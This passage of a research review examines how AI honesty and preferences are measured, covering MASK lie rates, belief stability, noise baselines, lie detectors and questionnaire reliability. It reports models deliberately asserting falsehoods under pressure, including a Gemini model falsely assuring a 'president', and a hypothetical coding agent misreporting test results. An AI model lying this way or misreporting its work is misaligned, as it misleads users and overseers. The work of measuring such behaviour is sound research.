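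GPT-4o's reports of lying matched the labels in 83.6 percent of clear cases. The benchmark labeled 44.5 percent of all examples as lies and 21.8 percent as honest, so a model that always reported lying would have matched about 67 percent of the clear cases. If GPT-4o reported lying as often as the benchmark did, Cohen's kappa was about 0.63, well above chance. But the follow-up question also prompts the model to reconsider the fact, so a model that had contradicted itself by accident could detect the error and report that its answer was untrue. The match is therefore better evidence that the model's belief stayed the same under pressure than that the model intended to deceive.

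### Two models with different numbers of beliefs

The headline score, P(lie), is the number of lies divided by the number of all propositions, including those without a stable belief. It is the product of two shares:

P(lie) = (share of propositions with a stable belief) × (share of those beliefs that the model contradicts)

Suppose two models face the same 100 propositions.

| | Model A | Model B |
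|---|---|---|
| Stable beliefs | 90 | 60 |
| Lies | 36 | 27 |
| Lies as a share of all propositions | 36% | 27% |
| Lies as a share of stable beliefs | 40% | 45% |

Model B looks more honest on the overall score but less honest when only its stable beliefs are counted. Its overall advantage comes from the 40 propositions on which it had no belief to contradict.

A larger test would not correct this. Scale Labs' MASK leaderboard uses the 500 private examples and ranks one model above another only if their 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. With the same rates on 500 examples, the intervals would be about 32 to 40 percent for A and 23 to 31 percent for B, so B would rank higher. The intervals for the rate of lying among examples with stable beliefs would overlap, so the models would tie on that measure.

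Scores from early 2025 show the problem in real models. The table gives four of the results that Ren and colleagues published, and its third and fourth columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% | 63.0% |
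| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% | 35.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the four, had the lowest headline rate of the 32 models listed, yet it lied in nearly half of the cases where it had a belief and took a position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most honest of the 32 by that measure. The measure excludes cases where a model evaded as well as those where it had no belief, so it differs from the last row of the example with models A and B.

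A reader of the benchmark's announcement objected that a score of 1 − P(lie) gives credit for evasion and for having no belief. Ren and colleagues replied that a model that always evades should count as lying 0 percent of the time, because the benchmark covers false statements, not misleading omissions. The reply defends the treatment of evasion but does not address missing beliefs, which are a gap in the evaluator's knowledge of the model.

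The paper also reports lie rates that exclude propositions on which a model had no belief. Excluding them affects one of its main findings. Across 27 models, the headline honesty score had a rank correlation of −0.60 with training compute, so models trained with more compute appeared less honest. The correlation was weaker, though still negative, without the "no belief" cases, and it disappeared on a stricter score based on ten runs. In a note to their announcement, Ren and colleagues therefore say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

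The right denominator depends on the purpose. The headline rate shows how often a user would receive a lie in situations like those in the test. The rate among stable beliefs comes closer to measuring how honestly the model reports what it believes, but it compares models on different propositions. B's 60 stable beliefs, for example, may mostly concern famous facts. A fairer comparison uses only the propositions on which both models have a stable belief.

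### When a contradiction is only noise

The consistency check removes many unstable propositions, but some pass by chance. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time, and pressure has no effect on it. Every contradiction the benchmark records would then be a false positive.

All three neutral answers match if the model gives its usual answer three times, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or the unusual one three times, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The proposition therefore passes 52 percent of the time. The answer under pressure is simply another draw. It contradicts the first kind of "belief" with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so the benchmark records a lie with probability

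0.512 × 0.2 + 0.008 × 0.8 = 0.109

That is 10.9 percent of all propositions, or 0.109 / 0.52 = 20.9 percent of those that pass. For a usual answer with probability p and k matching answers, the general formulas are

P(pass) = pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

P(false lie) = pᵏ(1 − p) + (1 − p)ᵏp

| Matching answers required | Propositions that pass | False lies, share of all propositions | False lies, share of those that pass |
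|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.0% | 10.9% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 2.1% | 20.0% |

A stricter check lowers the headline rate, but only by discarding propositions. Among those that remain, the model still seems to lie a fifth of the time, because matching answers in the past do not make its next answer any steadier. (The row for five treats the indirect questions as repetitions of the direct one.)

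Requiring more matching answers does help when some propositions are more stable than others, because it filters out more of the unstable ones. If half of the propositions always get the same answer and half behave as above, the rate of false lies among those that pass the check falls from 7.2 percent with three matching answers to 5.0 percent with five and 1.9 percent with ten.

The formulas also give an upper limit on how much of a score can be sampling noise. With three matching answers, false lies on yes-or-no propositions cannot exceed 12.5 percent of all propositions. With five, the limit is 6.7 percent. Such noise cannot explain most of GPT-4o's 44.5 percent, but it could explain a much larger share of Llama 3.2 1B's 13.1 percent.

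To find out how much is noise, an evaluator needs a baseline of repeated answers without pressure. The simplest way to get one is to ask the neutral question once more and score the reply as if it had followed a pressure prompt. In the example, this reply would contradict the elicited belief on 10.9 percent of propositions. The rate under pressure is also 10.9 percent, so the estimated effect of pressure is zero, which is correct.

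The baseline can also help estimate how often a model lies. Suppose pressure makes the same model deliberately contradict its elicited belief 30 percent of the time, and it otherwise answers as usual. Among propositions that pass the three-answer check, the contradiction rate is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.209 = 44.6 percent. Subtracting the baseline gives 23.7 points, which is too low because some lies replaced answers that would have been contradictions anyway. Dividing by the share of answers that would not have been contradictions, 0.237 / (1 − 0.209), recovers the 30 percent. This correction assumes that the model is equally likely to lie whether or not its answer would have changed by chance.

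Asking another neutral question measures only the noise between samples. A pressure prompt also differs from a neutral question in length, format and assigned role, any of which could change the answer. A better baseline keeps those features and removes only the incentive to say something false. The evaluator should also grade the baseline with the same judge, so that grading errors appear in both rates.

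Repeating the pressure prompt without a baseline makes the problem worse. To penalize occasional dishonesty, Ren and colleagues also count a model as lying if it contradicts its belief in any of ten runs. Under this rule, the model that ignores pressure would appear to lie on 46.5 percent of all propositions and on 89 percent of those that pass. In the real results, the lying rate nearly tripled over ten runs for Llama 3.2 1B and rose by a little over half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The small model's larger increase could reflect either unstable answers or occasional lying.

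### Scores since 2025

Newer models from the AI company xAI score much better than its Grok 2 did, although the company has since changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports dishonesty rates of 27 percent for Grok 4.20 and 43 percent for Grok 4 on a modified version of MASK. xAI counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, but divides the number of lies by the total number of questions, as in MASK's original headline score.

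That choice matters when a company uses the rate as a limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical LessWrong forum post, xAI set a threshold of 50 percent in 2025 and soon released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent. A model with stable beliefs on fewer than half of the questions could not exceed that threshold, even if it lied about every belief it had.

Later in 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reported rates of 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6 on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Both the model and the grading therefore changed after the 27 percent result, and the published rates do not separate their effects on the drop.

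Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

A baseline matters more than it did in 2025 because lying rates are now 1 or 2 percent. Suppose nine in ten propositions are perfectly stable and the tenth behaves like the 80 percent example. A three-answer check would then wrongly count 1.1 percent of all propositions as lies. That would have been negligible beside Grok 2's 63 percent, but it is almost as large as the difference between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

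### Did the model lie, or did its belief change?

Apart from noise, a contradiction might arise because the pressure prompt changes what the model believes, in which case the model's statement is sincere. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers too easily assume a belief measured in one context carries over to another.

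In their main example, the researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. An evaluator who had established that Gemini identifies itself as Gemini could label its new answer a lie. But the researchers found it very hard to get the model to drop the new identity. Doing so usually required convincing evidence that the model could not be Qwen, or prompts similar to those people use to break a model's safety rules. The researchers conclude that the system prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself.

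Smith and colleagues argue that persistent instruction-following does not fully explain Gemini's behavior, because the effect disappeared when the prompt included "Pretend you are Qwen" and when it assigned the model a far less plausible or fictional character. If obedience were the whole explanation, the model should have kept those roles too. Their argument is persuasive but not decisive, since an instruction to pretend also suggests that the model may stop pretending later.

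MASK prompts produced the opposite result. When told it could stop role-playing and asked to describe itself, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. This suggests that the prompts had not changed its beliefs, but it may still not have been lying. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are still safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, writing in the style of a novel and describing its posture and steady voice. It may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist does, without lying to the user.

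The researchers also asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except a Gemma model rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Because that question could make a model suspicious, the researchers separately asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written each prompt. It often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. Neither test shows what a model assumes about a prompt while answering it, before anyone has raised the issue.

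A single contradiction has at least four possible causes, and further questions can help separate them. If the model was inconsistent, its answers will also vary when the evaluator repeats the question without pressure. If it was lying or playing a role, it should return to its original answer once the evaluator removes the incentive or ends the role. A changed belief should persist and also affect the model's answers to related questions.

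The last test has a serious weakness, because a determined liar would also stick to its story. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model is a good way to learn what it believes only if it isn't keeping up a lie. Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants. With a model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and its only actions in a conversation are statements. An agent that uses tools offers better evidence. If a coding agent reports that its tests passed but then keeps trying to fix the failure, its actions contradict its report.

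### Measuring lies against the default assistant

Another option is to fix the point of comparison in advance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues define a model's default belief as the view it consistently expresses as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They test this by sampling five answers at temperature 1 under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They count a statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it suits the character the model is playing.

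For example, a model that ordinarily says the 1969 Moon landing was real will say, when told to be a conspiracy theorist, that the government filmed it on a set. That answer is a lie under this definition, but not under xAI's revised grading if the role-play was obvious. The researchers use the stricter rule because the reader sees the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it, though they acknowledge that such replies are not clear examples of deception.

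Under this definition, only the assistant's belief counts, so evaluators don't need to determine whether a prompt has changed the model's belief. Gemini's claim to be Qwen would be a lie no matter how firmly the model held to it. Evaluators can apply this rule consistently, but a high score shows only that the model contradicts its usual view in other roles, not that it knew its statements were false when it made them.

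Requiring five matching answers is a moderately strict test of stability. A question the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time passes in 33 percent of cases, and one it answers correctly 95 percent of the time passes in 77 percent. However, all five answers come from the same wording, so a belief can pass even if it changes when someone rephrases the question.

The researchers also discard every question that the assistant answers incorrectly. This suits their purpose of testing whether lie detectors, which are probes that read a model's internal activity, recognize falsehoods that the model tells in character. Many of the eight existing detectors failed to do so. But discarding these questions removes mistaken beliefs, which a general honesty evaluation has to include. It also leaves mostly elementary facts, such as whether the Earth goes around the Sun, on which large models' answers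 rarely vary.

### Degrees of belief stability

MASK and the default-belief test both divide propositions into those the model has a belief about and those it doesn't. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) replaces this division with a scale. The scale measures whether a model's support for a claim survives when the model considers that claim together with others it has not ruled out, which is different from answer stability.

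A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although the two look equally strong in isolation. The researchers define the graded stability of a believed statement P as

γ(P) = (number of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other statements x)

Here x ranges over every other statement in the test that the model either believes or is undecided about, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. Suppose there are 120 such statements, and the probability that Oslo is in Norway stays above the threshold given 102 of them. The belief then has a stability of 102/120 = 0.85. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, whose version counts a belief as stable only if its probability stays above the threshold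 given every such statement.

The researchers estimate the probabilities from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. A probe classifies each statement as true, false or neither for the model. A second probe does the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among statements that the first probe classifies as beliefs.

Researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. Models also tended to agree on which statements were unusually fragile given their probability, though the researchers note that shared features of the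 test could produce some of that agreement.

The most relevant result for honesty evaluations comes from conversations in which the model's beliefs were repeatedly challenged. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. The less stable beliefs moved further on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 percent). This is good evidence that the stability measure predicts something about behaviour, but the count does not show how much further the less stable beliefs moved. The 36 results are also not independent, because all the models saw the same statements.

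The method also has practical limits. It requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. One borderline statement can set the threshold for every other belief, and that threshold can be as low as one third.

Where an evaluator does have access, graded stability could help distinguish lies from changed beliefs. A pressure prompt surrounds a proposition with other claims, which are more likely to change a fragile belief than a stable one. If a model mostly contradicts its fragile beliefs, many of those contradictions may be sincere changes of mind. If it contradicts its most stable beliefs just as often, sincere changes of mind become less likely and lying or role-play more likely.

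## Self-reported preferences and traits

Preferences and personality traits have no answer key, so evaluators rely on reproducibility much more than they do when assessing stated confidence. When a model's answers change with the format of the question, evaluators usually have no outside evidence to tell them which answer to believe.

A model can give the same answer every time because it is repeating a stock reply. Its self-reports are therefore more likely to be reliable if they agree when the question is asked in very different ways, or if they match its behaviour, than if they are merely repeatable.

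### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

In August 2026, Hung tested whether a model's measured preferences depend on the instrument used. Hung ran all five instruments five times on each of eight models, with the same 15 outcomes, for a total of 11,400 calls at temperature 1. The instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. The table gives the variance components for the five models with complete data.

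| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | Some outcomes score higher across all models and instruments |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | An instrument raises the scores of some outcomes for all models |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | A model favours some outcomes more than other models do, whatever the instrument |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | A model does so only on a particular instrument |
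| Repeated runs | 0.3279 | The same model, instrument and outcome give different scores |

The variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's is 0.0279 + 0.1963 = 0.2242. The three-way interaction makes up 87.6 percent of it, so most of what looks distinctive about a model changes with the instrument. For a profile averaged over five instruments with five runs each, the generalizability coefficient is

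Eρ² = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

For one run of one instrument, which already takes several calls per outcome, the coefficient is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051. Repeating the instrument helps very little, because the coefficient cannot exceed 0.0279 / 0.2242 = 0.12 however many runs the evaluator adds.

To reach a coefficient of 0.80, the error variance has to fall to a quarter of 0.0279, or 0.00698. One instrument with five runs has an error variance of 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619, so the evaluator has to average over 0.2619 / 0.00698 = 37.5 instruments, rounded up to 38. This number is very uncertain. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the coefficient of 0.348 runs from about 0.03 to 0.58, so the evaluator could need anywhere from about 15 to more than 500 instruments.

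### What sets a model apart and what it prefers

The coefficient of 0.348 reflects only how each model differs from the others, and the five models were similar. Their profiles, averaged over instruments and runs, correlated at 0.62 to 0.95. This similarity lowers the coefficient, as any range restriction does, even if each model's ranking of the outcomes is fairly steady.

Someone who interviews a model before its retirement wants to know what that model prefers, whether or not other models prefer the same. For this purpose, the outcome component counts as universe-score variance and the instrument-by-outcome component counts as error. With Hung's components, the coefficient is 0.65 for the full design and 0.21 for one run of one instrument, and 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80. One instrument is still a poor basis for a conclusion, but the problem is less extreme than it would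 be with a coefficient of 0.051.

### Could estimation error explain the result?

Instruments can appear to disagree just because some are less precise. A forced-choice score in the study is based on 30 comparisons, while a score from a series of rising penalties is based on as few as five levels. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its answers on every instrument. The share of model-specific variance that depended on the instrument averaged 27.8 percent in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2 percent.

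The observed 87.6 percent is far above that, so estimation error alone is very unlikely to explain it. The result also held when Hung removed any one instrument or model. It fell furthest, to 77.7 percent, when Hung left out four outcomes that vary in probability, delay, duration or number. One instrument's verbal intensity scale did not fit these outcomes.

### From human oversight to weight deletion

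The overall figure conceals large differences between outcomes. The table shows a selection, with the coefficient for five instruments and five runs.

| Outcome | Variance between models | Model by instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Receiving criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
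| Leaving a distressing interaction | 0 | 0.326 | 0 |
| Memory across conversations | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Weight deletion | 0 | 0.683 | 0 |

Weight deletion means erasing the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models and already lets some Claude models end distressing conversations. Two of the outcomes that bear most directly on company policy therefore have a coefficient of zero.

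Hung replaced the negative estimates for these outcomes with zero, so a zero does not mean that the models were indifferent. The coefficient would also be zero if every model disliked weight deletion equally under every instrument. The large interaction of 0.683 rules this out and shows that differences between the models on weight deletion depended heavily on how Hung asked.

These coefficients are imprecise because they are based on only five models. The one for human oversight has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.99, and because it is the highest of 15, it may be high partly by chance.

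### Instruments that set different tasks

The five instruments differ in much more than wording. A model that rejects shutdown in a forced choice might still accept it in the tests with rising penalties, because in those tests it is instructed to collect as many points as possible. Such a difference in results would not be error in the ordinary sense.

The correlations between instruments fit this reading. Averaged over all eight models, forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own choices, and the numerical and verbal penalty scales correlated with each other at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical scale and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung cannot fully rule out a scoring error in the verbal scale, which used some new wording.

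The five instruments therefore amount to about three distinct methods. The estimate of 38 assumes that further instruments would differ from one another as these five do, but more versions of forced choice would mostly measure the same thing again. Hung also used only one wording per instrument, so some of the 87.6 percent may be an effect of wording that would shrink if each instrument appeared in several wordings.

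### The models that dropped out

The analysis needed a score in every cell, which excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, a model built on Llama's weights. Hermes hit the length limit on 32.4 percent of its responses. Claude refused 18.4 percent of the calls meant to produce a score, and when Hung asked for an exchange rate between outcomes, every usable answer was exactly zero.

Claude's refusals may reflect a consistent attitude towards such questions, but the variance components exclude them. The main result therefore does not cover models from Anthropic, whose retirement interviews prompted much of the interest in these measurements. It also does not cover interviews as a method, because the ones Hung conducted produced transcripts but no scores.

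Rescaling may also have added noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an exchange rate of zero 96 percent of the time but stayed in the analysis, and rescaling stretched its few other answers until its scores had the same total spread as a full set of varied scores. Such noise cannot explain the main result, which hardly changed when Hung removed any one instrument. Rescaling also erases the strength of preferences, so a model with almost no preferences looks as opinionated as one with strong preferences.

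### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a very different conclusion from forced choices alone. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs. They usually asked each question ten times and always averaged over both orders of the options. Then they fitted a model in which every outcome x has a utility with mean μ_x and variance σ_x²:

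P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84 percent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would be expected to produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. The rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages and when the prompts had typing errors, rephrased questions, different option labels or long stretches of unrelated computer code.

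Hung used the same forced-choice prompt, and the two results are compatible. Coherence means that choices made under one instrument fit together, while Hung's coefficient measures whether different instruments give the same preferences. If a model always chose the outcome with the shorter description, its choices would contain no cycles, but the resulting ranking would be meaningless outside that test.

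Tests with other instruments have been less favourable. Hung, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used trade-offs between points and penalties and found coherent preferences in only 10.4 percent of the combinations of model and category. Mazeika and colleagues, however, made one comparison outside forced choice, using open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

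### Indifference and the missing neutral option

When a comparison was close, some models chose the same label, A or B, even after the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way to express indifference, although position bias also affects knowledge tests. GPT-4o, for instance, chose A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit for many models.

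The improvement shows that averaging is sensible, but not that the model is expressing indifference. An ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern if it outweighed small differences in preference but not large ones.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effect of a neutral option by having GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. The model favoured some countries over others when there was no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when there was one.

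Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking depends largely on the format. The exchange rates therefore cannot safely be read as firm convictions about the value of lives. But developers would train a model to answer "No preference" to such a question, so the reply may be a stock phrase. Evidence about behaviour is needed to tell whether it is one or reflects a real lack of preference.

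### Do models act on their preferences?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for such evidence in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first confirmed that the models' forced choices were coherent. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 percent of the others on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and subject.

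The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. If preferences worked as incentives, a model would write better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. Judge models, which did not see the prize, preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 48.7 to 53.6 percent).

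The models could do better work, as judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Nor did the models simply ignore the prize, because prizes that funded generally harmful causes made the entries worse. The result is good evidence that a coherent ranking need not motivate a model. The ranking can still be meaningful, since a person can also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it.

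A model's choices may show its preferences more clearly than its self-reports do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The models also largely agreed (the median rank correlation was 0.79 for types of question). This is further evidence that many preferences are shared, which makes it hard to measure what is distinctive about one model.

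The choices still came from a single forced-choice format, and position bias was large. If two questions were equally attractive, six of the 20 models would have chosen the one in the same position at least 76 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues corrected for this when estimating the strength of preferences, but not when counting cycles. For professional tasks, leaving out the models with a strong position bias left only a weak correlation between capability and coherence, which could be due to chance.

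A model's choices can also differ from its stated preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that, in tasks where actions had uncertain results, preferences inferred from a model's choices described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did.

### Personality and value questionnaires

Researchers have given models many questionnaires designed for people. A typical item is a statement such as "I am an extrovert", which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Designers include reversed items, such as "I am an introvert", to detect people who agree with everything. A model that rates both statements 4 gets scores of 4 and 2 after the reversal, for an average of 3. This average suggests moderate extroversion, although the two answers contradict each other. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin,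 2027), a review of psychological research on models, cites a study in which models agreed with both statements.

Reversing the answer scale tests whether the order of the answers affects a model's score, because the statement itself stays the same. On a five-point scale, a model that always picks the first answer scores 5 in one direction and 1 in the other. Reporting only the average of 3 would make this order bias look like a neutral trait.

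Khan and colleagues reversed the scales of 180 opinion questions for five leading models from 2024 and early 2025. In a separate comparison, they had the models reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries. A claim that a model's values are closer to one country's than another's could therefore depend on the direction of the scale.

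Earlier questions also affect a model's answers if they remain in the conversation. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test, asking each question either on its own or after the previous questions and answers. When the questions were asked separately, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same rating under three orders of the answer options on only 11.7 percent of questions. When the previous questions and answers were kept, the figure rose to 59.2 percent. In that condition, the order of the questions affected Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B considerably, but the GPT models much less.

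The higher agreement is weak evidence of a stable personality. Keeping the conversation history made the answers more consistent, but it also changed the measured traits, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Lin points out that a model's first answer may depend on a superficial feature of the prompt, and that later answers may agree with it only because the model is continuing the existing text.

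Some questionnaire results have been reliable. Sandhan and colleagues cite a study of 18 models that found strong reliability and evidence of validity. Lin describes another study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, stayed stable for about four months and across two versions of the model. Lin suggests that such stability may occur because the questionnaire items appear in many training texts.

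### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with how the models tend to answer ordinary requests. The study used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. Ratings by 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values or traits. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was for a model and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits. The table gives the average rank correlations.

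| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and probable replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and probable replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the replies. Song and colleagues averaged over both directions of the answer scale, so a preference for the first or last answer cannot explain the gap. The gap also remained after they adjusted for reply length. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the two measures can be related.

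A likely reason is that models can recognize what a questionnaire measures. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same trait became less consistent. High internal consistency may therefore come partly from a model's understanding of which statements measure the same trait.

The low correlations are limited evidence. Each model's ranking is coarse because it covers only five traits, and the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The probability of a prepared reply is also an indirect measure of behaviour, because a model may rarely write any of the five replies. Still, the results are consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that highly reliable self-predictions had almost no relationship to what models did.

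*Beyond BFI* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for models, in which six models associated each of 5,000 common words with either "comedy" or "tragedy". The test was up to 45 percent more consistent than a Big Five questionnaire, and its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with how positive or negative the models' writing was.

For about a quarter of the English words, GPT-4o either changed its answer between two runs or gave a neutral one, but the total over thousands of words was still informative. The test and the writing both reflect positive and negative associations, so the high correlation is better evidence about the tone of a model's writing than about its personality.
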